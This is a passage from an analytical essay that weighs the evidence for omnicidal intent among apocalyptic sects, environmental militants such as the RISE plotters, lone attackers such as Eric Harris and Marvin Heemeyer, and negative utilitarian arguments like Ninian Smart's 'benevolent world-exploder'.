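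The Islamic State's prophecy was more military. Its followers expected to defeat the "Roman" armies of the West near Dabiq, a small town in northern Syria, and then to take Istanbul. The Antichrist would appear, Jesus would descend on Damascus, and God would finally cast those who rejected Islam into hellfire. Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the group's leader, told his followers that the final battles had begun and that prophecy guaranteed their victory. Humanities Futures' *Apocalyptic Politics* reports that in 2014 General Martin Dempsey, then chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, described the group as having an "apocalyptic, end-of-days strategic vision".

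In this story the fighters have to win battles and hold territory, and God does the rest. This is a plan for conquest that requires a living Muslim army at every stage. The story also proved easy to revise. *Jihad after the Fall of IS* (2023) draws on interviews about the jihadist milieu in Sweden, which had started to reframe the story after the Islamic State collapsed. If believers can rewrite a prophecy when their army loses, the original text is a poor guide to what they will do next.

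### Suicide without omnicide

Torres noticed that some apocalyptic groups have advocated mass killing and others have chosen mass suicide, but that no notable group has combined the two by deciding it must destroy the whole world, including itself, to save humanity.

The observation seems to hold, though Torres's examples don't fit it neatly. Torres classes Aum and the Islamic State as examples of omnicide, or "something along the lines of" it, although both groups expected some people to survive. Torres classes the Movement for the Restoration of the Ten Commandments of God, a Ugandan sect, as an example of suicide, but also describes it as having slaughtered 778 people after a prophecy failed and its members grew restless, which was mass murder. This does not refute the observation, since the sect was not trying to kill the rest of humanity, but it shows that a group can kill its own members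 without having any plan for the outside world.

Torres does not explain the gap. The two impulses may tend to work against each other. The members of Heaven's Gate had little reason to fight over the Earth because they thought they could leave for somewhere better, whereas Aum had good reason to stay alive because it expected to win a war and govern afterwards. A group with both impulses would need to believe that death benefits everyone and that it has a duty to share that benefit. Under Aum's doctrine of *poa*, most of this already applied to outsiders. A leader could plausibly extend it to the group's own members, which is roughly what Torres means by saying that the ingredients are already present in our culture.

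It is unclear how reassuring this gap is, because Torres is generalizing from a handful of famous groups, and an obscure sect with the missing combination might have left no trace. Torres also expects more apocalyptic movements as the climate worsens and species disappear. This prediction relies on Juergensmeyer, who found that people tend to see a crisis in cosmic terms when it threatens their basic identity, when losing is unthinkable, and when ordinary human effort seems unlikely to solve it. Environmental crises may well produce more apocalyptic groups, but it is much less clear that they would produce one that wants everyone to die, including its own members, because threatened people usually want to be saved.

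### Is "apocalyptic terrorism" a useful category?

Meggitt (2020), in *The Problem of Apocalyptic Terrorism*, argues that there are good grounds for abandoning the term. Some scholars use it to mean little more than "catastrophic", others include the hope of a new world, and others use it for ideas descended from ancient texts such as the Book of Revelation. Two experts can therefore agree that a group is apocalyptic while making quite different claims about it.

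Meggitt also thinks that the word makes people see religion as the explanation for everything a group does. Frances Flannery, a scholar of apocalyptic terrorism, emphasized a verse from Revelation about a pale horse in Anders Breivik's manifesto. Meggitt found that it was the only quotation from Revelation in 1,518 pages, and that Breivik quoted Tennyson's poems just as often. Even sincere believers may hold their apocalyptic ideas loosely or only now and then. Meggitt adds that groups are often most violent when these beliefs are fading and members are leaving. Aum fits this pattern only partly, since members were defecting before the subway attack but its talk of a final war was becoming more extreme.

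Meggitt calls the resulting mistake "pale horse syndrome", the habit of too readily seeing an existential threat. There were many such false positives after Aum. For years the Japanese media looked for the "next Aum" and applied the label to many groups, none of which showed violent tendencies. The Chinese government cited Aum to justify its crackdown on the spiritual movement Falun Gong. In *Spectres and shadows*, Reader (2002) examined how intelligence reports such as the FBI's Project Megiddo used Aum as a "textbook case" when they assessed the danger from religious groups around the year 2000.

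The focus on Aum may also have led officials to miss other threats. Reader recounts that after 1995, American officials came to expect terrorism to be religious, indiscriminate, and chemical or biological. The political scientist David Rapoport objected that focusing on such attacks was wasteful and that guns and bombs still deserved most of the attention, but few listened. Two former White House counterterrorism officials, Daniel Benjamin and Steven Simon, later argued that the focus on Aum had helped to leave the country unprepared for the attacks of 11 September 2001. Officials had been partly right about who to worry about, since those attackers were also religious, but they had expected the wrong kind of weapon.

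The intelligence historian Christopher Andrew, in a published response to Meggitt, sympathized with his frustration but warned against dismissing the danger. Osama bin Laden told his followers in 1998 that acquiring weapons of mass destruction was a religious duty, and Britain's security service disrupted an al-Qaeda attempt to obtain material for biological weapons a year before the September 11 attacks. Andrew expected the disruption caused by Covid-19 to interest the Islamic State's successors in engineered pandemics. These are good reasons to worry about terrorists with such weapons, but weaker reasons to treat apocalyptic groups as a separate category, because al-Qaeda's interest in the weapons does not depend on a belief that the world is ending.

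A better defence is to narrow the category, which Meggitt also suggests if scholars refuse to give up the word. Saiya (2018), in *Confronting Apocalyptic Terrorism*, considers only terrorists who believe they have a role in bringing about the apocalypse. This includes Aum but excludes the Jehovah's Witnesses and the millions of Americans in the Pew poll. Meggitt's complaint that "apocalyptic" is too Christian a word for movements with a cyclical view of time also applies less to Aum, since Asahara borrowed from Revelation and used the Japanese form of "Armageddon".

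Comparing France and Japan, Saiya argues that repression and overwhelming force perpetuate the conditions in which apocalyptic terrorism grows. If he is right, mistaking a harmless sect for a dangerous one could waste police time and might also confirm the sect's belief that it has enemies. Aum fits this argument poorly, because its leaders were beating members and covering up a death before they faced any serious outside pressure. The threat of a police raid does seem to have prompted the subway attack, but by then Aum had killed people in Matsumoto, and waiting longer would have left it with its laboratories and sarin.

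## Have environmental militants tried to wipe out humanity?

An environmental militant who wanted humanity gone would be killing people for the good of everything else, rather than for their own good, as Aum's doctrine of *poa* had it. The usual starting point is biocentrism, the view that humans have no more intrinsic value than other living things. This view alone doesn't give anyone a reason to hurt people. Torres describes it as the founding philosophy of the radical environmental movement.

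### From equal worth to extinction

Torres explains how biocentrism might appeal to a would-be killer with an example about cockroaches. Suppose scientists found that the world's wild vertebrates had declined by 52 percent between 1970 and 2010, that a mass extinction was under way, and that the American cockroach was almost entirely to blame. People would exterminate the cockroach. But the real culprit is humanity, so someone who thinks humans are worth no more than cockroaches might conclude that humanity should go the same way. (The 52 percent comes from the conservation group WWF and is an average of the declines in the animal populations that researchers monitor. Torres takes it to mean that the total number of wild vertebrates halved, which is not what it measures.)

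The example is weaker than it looks, because people would be quick to exterminate the cockroach only if they cared very little about cockroaches. A consistent biocentrist should be reluctant to wipe out either species. This is fairly explicit in deep ecology, a philosophy that values nature apart from its usefulness to people. Best and Nocella, in *Igniting a Revolution*, reprint a platform for the movement by Bill Devall and George Sessions. Its first principle is that the flourishing of human and nonhuman life both have value in themselves. The diversity of life forms also has value under the platform, so the extinction of *Homo sapiens* would be a loss too. The platform also allows humans to reduce that diversity to satisfy their vital needs, which would make little sense if humans ought not to exist.

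A militant who accepts biocentrism needs at least three further premises to justify killing everyone. One is that humans cannot reform, because if people could learn to live without destroying other species, there would be no need to get rid of them. This is a very strong prediction, since it has to hold for every society, including those that have done little damage so far.

The militant must also believe that interests can be added up across species, so that a large enough gain for other creatures would outweigh eight billion human deaths. Equal worth doesn't imply this. Most people think all humans have equal worth, but also that it would be wrong to kill one person and use the organs to save five. Dave Foreman, a co-founder of the radical group Earth First!, came closer to the premise when he put the long-term health of the Earth ahead of human welfare, but he also wanted activists to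 treat people with kindness and compassion.

The last premise is that violence is permissible. Taylor (1998), in *Religion violence and radical environmentalism*, describes a movement that holds all life sacred, draws on egalitarian and pro-peasant politics, and expects an apocalyptic collapse. The first two beliefs are reasons not to kill people. The third could encourage violence by making activists desperate, or discourage it by letting them wait for the end, as most religious believers do.

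The Earth Liberation Front, a network of anonymous saboteurs, rejected violence against people in its guidelines but allowed economic sabotage and property destruction. Any action that followed the guidelines could count as the front's. Its claim to be nonviolent is therefore partly true by definition, because an attack meant to kill people would not have counted. Such an attack would still have made the news under another name. According to Torres, the FBI considered some affiliates of the front and its animal-rights counterpart among the most serious domestic terror threats in the United States, but the great majority of environmentalist movements have been peaceful.

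### RISE

The environmentalists who came closest to trying to wipe out humanity were two teenagers at a Chicago city college, Allen Schwander (Schwandner in some sources), 19, and Steven Pera, 18. Their group, RISE, apparently began in mid-November 1971. According to a police informant, who had forgotten what the I stood for, the name was an acronym whose words included "reconstruction", "society" and "extermination".

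Schwander kept a six-page manifesto in a binder in his apartment. According to a scholarly case study quoted in *The Rise and Fall of R.I.S.E* (Koerner, 2013), he argued in it that humanity was destroying itself and the planet, and that the only way to save the environment was to wipe out everyone except a select few who would live in harmony with nature. He wanted eight couples to repopulate the Earth.

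Schwander evidently accepted that violence was permissible and that nature's interests could outweigh most people's lives. But he rejected the premise that no humans can reform, because he thought the people he chose could, so RISE was not strictly omnicidal. If the plan had worked, it might still have ended humanity by mistake, because a few illnesses or infertile couples could have wiped out a founding population of sixteen.

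Pera handled the science. *Bioterrorism and Biocrimes* (Carus, 1998), a catalogue of terrorist and criminal cases, describes him as a C student who had dropped every course except biology, which gave him access to a college laboratory. He also volunteered at a hospital laboratory until staff found him growing cultures unrelated to their research, destroyed the cultures and threw him out. The pair planned to inoculate their members and then contaminate Chicago's water supply.

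Police believed that RISE had seven or eight members. Two new recruits, apparently alarmed by the plan, went to the police on 16 January 1972. They had already received injections that were supposed to protect them and were due for another. The authorities put a heavy guard on the city's two main water treatment plants and arrested Schwander and Pera two days later. Police thought the attack was only days away. Laboratory tests apparently confirmed that Schwander and Pera had dangerous bacteria, but Carus lists the case as a threatened use because they never released anything.

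Koerner notes that the press treated the pair as incompetent fools, but according to the case study, they had material that could have caused grave damage. Both may be right. Contaminating Chicago's water might have made many people there ill, but it would not have reached most of humanity, and the accounts of the plot don't explain how Schwander meant to reach everyone else.

The prosecutor, Edward Hanrahan, described the motive differently, calling RISE a white racist organization whose inoculated members would form the basis of a "new master race". The manifesto is better evidence, because Schwander wrote it for his own purposes, whereas Hanrahan was speaking publicly about people he was prosecuting. But a plan to breed all future humans from eight hand-picked couples is close to a master-race scheme, whatever Schwander thought about race.

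The two skipped bail in March 1972 and flew from Jamaica to Cuba in a small plane in May. The FBI said they had hired the plane, but *Chicagoan Killed in Cuba Jail?* (Petaque and Braden, 1978) says they reportedly hijacked it. Cuba later imprisoned Schwander, and Carus could not establish what became of him. According to Petaque and Braden, six skyjackers whom Cuba had expelled said he had been beaten to death in prison in 1974. One of them, Garland Grant, said he had seen the prison's director beat a man he knew as Allan Switzer, and federal authorities were almost certain this was Schwander.

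Pera returned to the United States and gave himself up around the end of 1974. He got five years' probation in a plea agreement, and a court apparently ended it after less than two. This was a light sentence for someone accused of plotting to kill most of the world. The court may not have considered him very dangerous, or the case may have been harder to prove three years later.

### Manifestos, notices and a button

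The Gaia Liberation Front's stated aims were more extreme than RISE's, because it wanted no survivors. In an interview, a spokesperson for the front supported voluntary extinction but argued that it would be too slow, even if everyone immediately stopped having children. The spokesperson approved of forced sterilization and said that the front would welcome a virus that killed people. When asked why they hadn't committed suicide, the spokesperson said that they did more good by promoting extinction than harm by staying alive.

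The manifesto contains all three premises, and its aim is omnicidal in the strict sense, if anybody meant it. The World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Church of Euthanasia Timeline* calls the front "amorphous", and it may never have been much more than a manifesto. In 1998 its web address apparently belonged to the Church of Euthanasia, an organization that opposed having children and drew on the nonsense art of the Dadaists for its protests. A mailing-list post by Cline-James (1998) quotes an earlier message whose author thought the front's claims seemed more like "black humor". This is a good reason not to count the front as a group that tried to kill everyone, though it doesn't prove that the manifesto was a joke.

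The 1989 notice in the *Earth First! Journal* may also have been a joke. It warned that a virus harmful to other species would be "just another technological fix", which sounds like a parody of the movement's own complaints about technology. The notice was also a request for someone else to do the research, and there is no sign that anyone did.

Pentti Linkola probably meant what he said about pressing a button to kill millions, but he wanted far fewer humans, not extinction. In his best-known image, the Earth is a lifeboat with too many people trying to climb aboard, and those who love life take an axe to the extra hands on the side to save the people already in it. He spent his life working as a fisherman and writing about these views.

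### Militants with narrower aims

On 1 September 2010, James Lee entered the Discovery Channel's building near Washington with a gun and explosives and took hostages. During several hours of negotiation, he demanded programmes that would teach viewers how to improve the natural world and "reverse human civilization". He also wanted people to stop having children, whom he called future pollution. Police snipers killed him when he aimed his gun at a hostage, and no one else died.

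Torres thought that Lee would probably have sterilized everyone if he could, and Lee may well have wanted humanity to die out. But he demanded better television, which would be pointless without viewers who could change their minds. He was still trying to persuade people, though by terrible means, so his attack is weak evidence that he wanted to kill everyone.

Ted Kaczynski's bombs killed three people and injured 23 between 1978 and 1995, but he did not expect them to bring down industrial society by themselves. In his view, that would take a revolution, which could be sudden or take a few decades, and might not need violence. The revolution's target was the "economic and technological basis of the present society", so militants who share his views would presumably want to destroy AI as well.

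Kaczynski acknowledged in his manifesto that a sudden collapse would kill many people, because the world could no longer feed its population without advanced technology. He accepted those deaths so that the survivors could be free, so he was not omnicidal in the strict sense. Torres still considered people like him an agential risk, because the collapse would also count as an existential catastrophe if industry never recovered.

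The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, by contrast, wants humanity to go extinct but rejects violence. Its founder, Les Knight, summarizes the goal as "live long and die out", a motto quoted in the listing for his podcast interview with Maiden Mother Matriarch, *The man who wants humans to go extinct*. Knight wants people to choose not to have children. If everyone agreed, the last human would die within a century or so. Everyone alive now will die by then anyway, so his plan requires no additional deaths. The movement is omnicidal only if wanting extinction is the same as wanting people dead.

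Voluntary extinction is close to impossible because it needs the consent of practically everyone on Earth, so a believer who lost patience might turn to coercion. The Gaia Liberation Front's speaker made that argument. Yet the ideas of voluntary and forced extinction have circulated among the same activists for decades, apparently without leading any believer from the first to the second. Knight (2000), in *These EXIT Times, Special Earth First! Journal Edition*, even brought the voluntary version to the magazine that had once advertised for a virus.

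### Has the threat grown since 2016?

In 2016 Torres predicted that climate change and the loss of species could significantly fuel ecoterrorism over the coming decades, and quoted Frances Flannery making a similar prediction. Torres expected more activists to blame industrial society as the damage became more obvious. A sudden collapse of ecosystems, which some scientists thought possible, could then push them towards violence. Torres added that the largest group of Earth Liberation Front members were well-educated men comfortable with technology, so new recruits might be unusually capable.

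So far, the prediction has been right about the environment but not about the violence. By 2024 WWF's figure for the average decline in monitored wildlife populations had reached 73 percent, measured from 1970 to 2020. The best-known new movements, such as Extinction Rebellion and Just Stop Oil, blocked roads, glued themselves to things and threw soup at the glass covering a Van Gogh. They were disruptive and often unpopular, but committed to nonviolence. When Kallenborn and Ackerman looked in 2023 for environmentalists who might want to end humanity or civilization, they still relied on RISE, Kaczynski and the 1989 notice.

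The deadliest attackers to use environmental arguments in these years were white supremacists. The man who murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019 called himself an eco-fascist. A few months later, a gunman who killed 23 people in El Paso, Texas, complained in his manifesto about pollution and overconsumption as well as immigration. Both men wanted to protect their own group by killing members of others. Environmental decline could lead more people to think like them, which would make terrorism worse without producing anyone who wants humanity extinct.

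Ten years is too short to refute a forecast about decades, and the sudden ecological collapse that worried Torres most has not happened. But the forecast was about ecoterrorism in general, most of which has been sabotage. A tenfold increase in arson at construction sites would confirm it but provide very little evidence about the risk of omnicide. People who become desperate about the environment usually want to protect a world that includes their children, or they decide not to have children. To become omnicidal, they would have to give up on everyone else too, and worsening environmental news does not seem to have led many people to do that.

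## What do lone attackers with private grievances show?

Unlike apocalyptic believers and environmental militants, lone actors have no doctrine that justifies killing, only private reasons, often a grudge against particular people. In the *Bulletin* article, Torres gave school shooters as an example and described them as individuals who "simply want to kill as many people as possible before dying". For such a person to become omnicidal, their hatred or despair would have to spread from a few classmates, or a town council, to everyone alive.

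Torres suspected, without giving figures, that this type has the most potential members. That is plausible, because anyone can feel humiliated, whereas someone who joins a doomsday cult has to find it and accept its theology. Torres also expected environmental decline to produce more lone attackers, because desperate people treat each other worse. But very few people with a grudge attack anyone, and a grudge against a school is very different from a grudge against all of humanity. Torres's main evidence that someone could develop the second kind is Eric Harris.

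### What Eric Harris wrote

In the year before he and Dylan Klebold attacked Columbine High School, Eric Harris wrote about a dozen entries in a journal. Sources close to the investigation read parts of it to a Salon reporter (*Kill mankind. No one should survive*, 1999). In those parts, Harris recalled the Nazis' "final solution" and wrote that his own was to "kill mankind" and leave no survivors.

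Harris didn't stick to his wish to "kill mankind". *Themes in the Writings of Eric Harris*, by the psychologist Peter Langman (2009), arranges Harris's remarks by subject and gives the page number of each in the sheriff's files, which shows how close together the contradictions are. One page after "kill mankind", Harris wondered whether he wanted all humans dead or only the "civilized" ones, and considered leaving some tribes in the rain forest. "Hmm, I'll think about that," he wrote. On the next page he wanted to kill everyone except about five people. On the page after that he would have nuked the world, although he wrote that there were around ten people he didn't want to die, and also mentioned up to 100 in his school alone whom he wanted to live.

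Some of Harris's other remarks imply that he wanted some people to survive. He loved the idea of natural selection and wanted it to remove everyone he considered stupid or weak, after which the human race might "be proud of itself". Elsewhere he thought he would want humans to go extinct.

He also wrote long lists of things he hated, introducing each with "You know what I hate?" He listed mankind in the same format as *Star Wars* fans, people who say "expresso" and the WB television network.

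### What he planned and did

According to Salon, Harris gradually narrowed his target from mankind to the city of Denver, and finally to his school, but the dates don't fit this account very well. Westword's *I'm Full of Hate and I Love It*, based on a copy of the journal, describes an entry from 26 April 1998 that set the attack for the following April. Harris had already decided where to park, what to wear and when the most students would be in the building. About six months later, according to the Taipei Times (2006), he wrote that his goal was "to destroy as much as possible". In Langman's compilation, that entry has the same page number as the remark about sparing five people, so he was writing about killing nearly everyone on Earth long after he had chosen the school.

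Even the plan to attack the school included a personal grudge. Harris wanted to begin the day by torturing and killing the family of Brooks Brown, a classmate he had threatened online.

On 20 April 1999 he and Klebold carried two 20-pound propane bombs into the school cafeteria. According to the governor's Columbine Review Commission (2001), they intended to shoot the survivors as they fled. The reference publisher EBSCO reports that they hoped to kill as many as 500 people. According to Education Week (2000), the sheriff's report concluded that the bombs were powerful enough to kill all the students who would soon have come in for lunch. The bombs failed, so the pair began shooting. They murdered 12 students and a teacher, and killed themselves 47 minutes after the shooting began. Ten of the students were killed in the library within seven and a half minutes.

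The bombs are probably the best evidence for Torres's view of Harris. A bomb in a cafeteria kills whoever is there, and Harris planted one even though he must have known that it could kill some of the 100 people he wanted to live. Someone who says he would spare ten people, and so is not omnicidal in the strict sense, might therefore still press a button that killed everyone.

### Would he have pressed the button?

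Torres answered yes for both attackers because they seemed to want revenge on bullies. Torres asked what better way there was to show others "who's boss" than to "go out with the ultimate bang".

An attacker who wants fame needs people to survive. Kate Battan, the lead investigator of the Columbine shooting, told Salon that fame was the pair's biggest single reason for the attack and that their other justifications were "just smoke". Other investigators agreed, though some put more weight on the pair's belief in their own superiority. Harris wrote that he wanted to leave a lasting impression on the world. He also left advice for the survivors, telling them not to blame the school, change its policies or put police everywhere. Killing everyone at once would have given him no fame and little revenge, since his enemies would have died without learning who had killed them.

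Later attackers have wanted to be famous like Harris. In 2025 US authorities adopted the category "nihilistic violent extremism" for violence that is driven by hatred of society in general and fits no ordinary ideology. Lawfare describes two such school shooters, Natalie Rupnow, who wore a shirt from a band Harris had liked, and Solomon Henderson, who wrote "NO LIVES MATTER" in his manifesto. Both hoped to be counted among earlier mass killers and admired by online fans who called for ever more depraved violence. This is much better evidence of a desire for notoriety and cruelty than of a wish for human extinction.

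Torres also pointed to the pair's "dual proclivities for homicide and suicide", and thought that people like them could bring about "true omnicide" if they got hold of advanced technologies. But true omnicide requires wanting everyone dead, and plenty of people have been homicidal and suicidal without wishing humanity any harm. In a typical murder-suicide, a man kills his partner or former partner and then himself. He kills her because of their relationship, and has no quarrel with people he has never met. School shooters choose their victims less carefully, and, as Lawfare notes, they often plan to die at the end. A readiness to die removes one deterrent to omnicide without giving the attacker a reason to kill strangers on another continent.

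According to Westword, Harris and Klebold first imagined escaping after the massacre to an island, or to a tribe that would take them in. At that stage they were not planning for the end of humanity, since they hoped to survive and live with other people. They settled on suicide as the plan became more serious, because they didn't want the police to take them alive.

Such a wish may not last long. Hempel, Meloy and Richards found in their study of mass murderers that the trigger was usually a major loss, such as a job or a relationship, so the worst of the rage may be limited to one period of the killer's life. Harris worked on his plan to attack the school for a year, but his opinion of the rest of humanity changed from page to page of his journal. He told himself not to be "sidetracked" by sympathy or mercy, so he evidently expected to feel some. After buying guns at a show in late 1998,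 he wrote that it was a shame his father hadn't been there, because they would have done "some major bonding". In his last entry, two weeks before the attack, he complained that people had left him out of "so many fun things". He was 17, and he seems to have been hurt by other people's indifference at least as much as he wanted them dead.

### Boasts and plans

It is hard to know how much of the journal Harris meant. One investigator told Salon that many teenagers talk like that, and Battan, after reading all of it, asked, "What do they really feel? Who knows." Harris condemned racism on his website but boasted in his journal of being a racist. Some of his ideas may not have been his own. Langman (2010), in *Influences on the Ideology of Eric Harris*, found so many parallels between Harris and the cult leader Charles Manson, about whom Klebold had written a research paper, that he thought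 Harris might have modelled himself on Manson.

In her doctoral dissertation, *The Role of Fantasy in Mass and Serial Murder*, Murray (2011) argues that violent fantasies give killers some relief from a reality they can't cope with. She identifies several common scripts, including revenge and a combination of suicidal and homicidal thoughts. If Harris was using his journal for this kind of relief, we can learn little from the number of victims he imagined, because writing about killing six billion people takes no more effort than writing about killing six.

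Such writing can still be a sign of danger. Harris carried out the attack he described, so dismissing his whole journal as teenage bluster would have been a serious mistake. He acted on the practical parts, recording the guns and ammunition he had bought, the bombs he had made and the weapons he had tested. He also wrote about stealing a plane and crashing it into New York, but there is no sign that he prepared for that.

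A defender of Torres could fairly reply that Harris prepared only for the school because a school was the most he could manage, and he had no way to nuke the world. But then the case for the button rests entirely on the least reliable parts of his writing. It seems quite possible that Harris would have pressed it on a bad day, but also that he would have thought of the ten people, or of the missing audience, and put it off. "Yes, they would have pushed it" is therefore too confident, especially about Klebold. According to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Columbine killers’ journals show detailed plans for attack*, Klebold wrote in Harris's yearbook that "so many people need to die", which does not mean everyone.

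### Marvin Heemeyer's bulldozer

Marvin Heemeyer, 52, owned a muffler shop in Granby, Colorado, and had fought for years against a concrete plant next door. When the town approved the plant, he sued and lost. He spent about eighteen months secretly covering a bulldozer with steel and concrete. On 4 June 2004 he drove it through 13 buildings in a little over two hours, causing about $7 million of damage. He shot himself when the machine got stuck in the basement of a hardware store, and nobody else was killed.

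Torres thought Heemeyer wanted to wreck things but not to kill people, relying on sympathetic residents who said he had gone out of his way not to hurt anyone. The sheriff's department thought the town had mostly been lucky. Snopes (2017) recounts that Heemeyer fired repeatedly at Cody Docheff, who was trying to stop him with a front-end loader, and then at two state troopers. He also fired 15 rounds from a heavy rifle at electrical transformers and propane tanks near a housing complex for elderly people. People had been inside 11 of the 13 buildings until moments before he hit them, and the library had been running a children's programme. Torres conceded in a note that luck may have played a part. A safer reading is that Heemeyer aimed mainly at buildings and didn't much care who was nearby.

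Heemeyer's grudge did spread to new targets, but each had some connection to the original quarrel, which never got beyond the town. He destroyed the home of an 82-year-old woman whose late husband had been mayor when the dispute began. George Davis, a local builder, had signed Heemeyer's first petition against the plant but refused to sign a second. Heemeyer pushed Davis's truck through the front of his business, according to The Spokesman-Review's *20 years after a bulldozer rampage in a small Colorado town* (2024). Heemeyer also recorded hours of tapes explaining how the town had wronged him, and a man who wants other people to admit he was right about a zoning decision needs some of them to be alive.

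Harris and Heemeyer have so little in common that we probably shouldn't generalize about them as a type. The philosophy paper *Are Mass Shooters a Social Kind?* similarly argues that grouping people under the narrower category of mass shooters does little to reduce gun violence and sustains a moral panic that harms already vulnerable people. It recommends more specific descriptions.

### Mental illness

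Research on mass killers gives only limited support to the common assumption that anyone who wants to kill everybody must be mentally ill. In *Offender and Offense Characteristics of a Nonrandom Sample of Mass Murderers*, Hempel, Meloy and Richards examined 30 killers from a fifty-year period in the United States and Canada. They found paranoid and depressive conditions, as well as personality disorders. Killers who were psychotic (out of touch with reality) at the time caused significantly more deaths.

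As its title states, the study used a nonrandom sample, so it can't show how common mental illness is among mass murderers in general. Because it included only killers, it also can't show how often people with these conditions become violent. Depression alone affects hundreds of millions of people, and nearly all of them never attack anyone, so something besides illness must help explain why these 30 people did.

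Psychosis doesn't always prevent a person from planning. SchoolShooters.info, a website that collects documents about school shootings, cites Seung Hui Cho, who murdered 32 people at Virginia Tech in 2007. He had psychotic symptoms but went to classes, handed in homework, wrote a novel and assembled a manifesto of text, photographs and video. So a severe illness would not rule out a complicated plot, but a weapon that could end humanity would take far more sustained work than Cho's attack, which required only guns.

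Diagnosing the dead is even less reliable. Immelman (2004), in *Eric Harris*, concluded from Harris's journal that his personality was consistent with malignant narcissism, a combination of narcissism, antisocial behaviour, paranoia and aggression. This may describe the journal well, but a diagnosis based on the journal can't also explain it. Heemeyer's belief that God had chosen him for the task may have been a delusion, but Patrick Brower, the newspaper editor who barely escaped when the bulldozer hit his office, was not sure that illness had anything to do with the attack. He told Colorado Public Radio that there might have been "an edge of narcissism", but his gut feeling was that Heemeyer had acted out of pride, anger and disgust.

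An illness might affect whether someone attacks, or how many people they manage to kill, without making them want to kill everyone. A psychotic man who shoots ten people in an office, for example, may have no opinion about the rest of humanity. Hempel and colleagues measured how many people died, so their results don't show how many the killers wanted to kill.

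## Does negative utilitarianism imply that one should destroy the world?

A moral idealist would end humanity because a moral argument persuaded them, not because of a grudge or a prophecy. The best-known such argument starts from the negative utilitarian aim of minimizing suffering and concludes that killing everyone would be right. Philosophers have mostly used it as an objection to negative utilitarianism, reasoning that killing everyone would obviously be wrong, so a theory that implies otherwise must be false. But a sincere negative utilitarian could accept the conclusion instead of rejecting the theory.

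### Popper's remark and Ninian Smart's reply

The philosopher Karl Popper suggested in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) that people should demand "the least amount of avoidable suffering for all" instead of the greatest happiness for the greatest number. He thought that someone who is suffering has a claim on our help, while someone who is doing well has no similar claim to be made happier. He was writing partly against utopian politicians, who might excuse a dictatorship by pointing to the happiness it would eventually produce.

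R. N. (Ninian) Smart answered him in *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958). Smart imagined a ruler with a weapon that could instantly and painlessly destroy the human race. Everyone alive would have died eventually, and there would certainly have been some suffering before then, so using the weapon would be bound to reduce suffering. If reducing suffering is all that matters, the ruler would have a duty to use it. Smart called this ruler a "benevolent world-exploder" and thought we would "assuredly regard such an action as wicked".

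Some catalogues credit *Negative utilitarianism* (1958) to J. J. C. Smart, a prominent utilitarian who later discussed the argument several times. In a 1989 chapter of the same title, he attributed it to "my brother Ninian Smart". The Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius had published a similar objection to his own moral theory in 1955.

The argument runs as follows:

1. An act is right if and only if it leaves no more suffering than any available alternative.
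2. Someone could kill everyone painlessly and leave no suffering behind.
3. Every alternative would leave some suffering.
4. So, by the first premise, killing everyone would be right and doing anything else would be wrong.
5. But killing everyone would be wrong.
6. So the first premise is false.

The argument is valid, so a defender of negative utilitarianism has to reject a premise. The second premise requires more than Smart's ruler could achieve, because his weapon kills only humans and would leave the animals suffering. (Smart suggests that the ruler would save the animals too, but does not explain how.) But a weapon that kills every creature able to suffer is easy to imagine, so this objection does little to help the defender.

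The killing doesn't have to be painless, either. Smart pointed out that a murdered man would usually have suffered much more from bad teeth and poor health, had he lived, than he did from "the brief misery of the stiletto". If the only aim is to minimize suffering, a painful massacre could be right as long as it prevented more pain than it caused.

Popper avoided the argument's conclusion by rejecting its first premise. According to Ord's *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* (2013), Popper conceded that the unpleasant conclusion would probably follow if minimizing suffering were a criterion of right action. But he had meant it only as one of three rules of thumb for public policy, alongside tolerating the tolerant and resisting tyranny. Smart had anticipated a reply like this. He thought we resist even benevolent tyrants because tyranny leads to misery in the long run, and that reason would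 not apply to someone who destroyed the world. This answers people who oppose tyranny only because of the misery it causes, but not people who think it is wrong in itself to decide for everyone else whether they live.

### Four versions of the theory

Suppose that if humanity continues, the future will contain 1,000 units of happiness and 100 units of suffering. A classical utilitarian, who gives the two equal weight, subtracts the suffering from the happiness and gets +900. A strong negative utilitarian ignores the happiness, however much there is, and gets −100. An empty world scores 0 for both, so the classical utilitarian wants humanity to continue and the strong negative utilitarian does not.

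Many people who call themselves negative utilitarians do give happiness some weight. Ord distinguishes four versions, and calls the strong one "absolute".

| Version | How it weighs happiness | Is the empty world better in the example? |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Happiness counts for nothing | Yes |
| Lexical | Happiness counts, but no amount outweighs any suffering, however slight | Yes |
| Lexical-threshold | No amount of happiness outweighs suffering beyond a certain point | Only if some of the 100 units are beyond that point, or the milder suffering outweighs the happiness |
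| Weak | Suffering counts more than happiness, at some rate of exchange | Only if suffering counts more than ten times as much |

Smart's argument applies in full to the strong and lexical versions. The lexical version does avoid another problem with the strong one. Ord imagines a utopia whose people are about to lose nearly all their joy and be left with muzak and potatoes, but no suffering. A strong negative utilitarian would not care whether this happened. A lexical one would prefer that they keep the joy, because neither outcome involves suffering and happiness can break the tie. But if giving up all that joy would prevent one inhabitant from pricking a thumb on a rose thorn, the lexical view implies that it would be better to give it up.

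On the threshold version, enough happiness can outweigh a pinprick but not extreme agony. Ord objects that a series of barely noticeable steps connects the two. If no single step makes suffering infinitely worse, agony is only some finite number of times worse than a pinprick, and enough happiness should be able to outweigh it. Knutsson (2016) answers that the line doesn't have to be sharp, just as some people are bald and others aren't, though no single hair makes the difference. He adds that the value of happiness might have a ceiling. If all the happiness in the world were worth at most 1 million units, it could not outweigh suffering that counts for 2 million. This avoids the infinite jump Ord objects to, but it means that once the world is happy enough, making another billion people happy would add almost no value.

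Whether the weak version implies that one should destroy the world depends on how much more it weights suffering than happiness. If suffering counts five times as much, the future in the example scores +500. If it counts twenty times as much, the future scores −1,000, and the view implies that destroying the world would be better. Ord doubts that such weights make sense, since a unit of happiness and a unit of suffering have to be equal in some respect before anyone can say that one matters more. Suppose they are equal in how much they affect a person's well-being. Then everyone might want to accept 5 units of suffering for 10 of happiness, and a weak negative utilitarian who weights suffering three to one would have to stop them. Knutsson replies that the units could measure how strong a feeling is, and that suffering of a given strength might be worse for a person than equally strong happiness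 is good for them. In that case, the people who wanted the trade would be wrong about their own interests.

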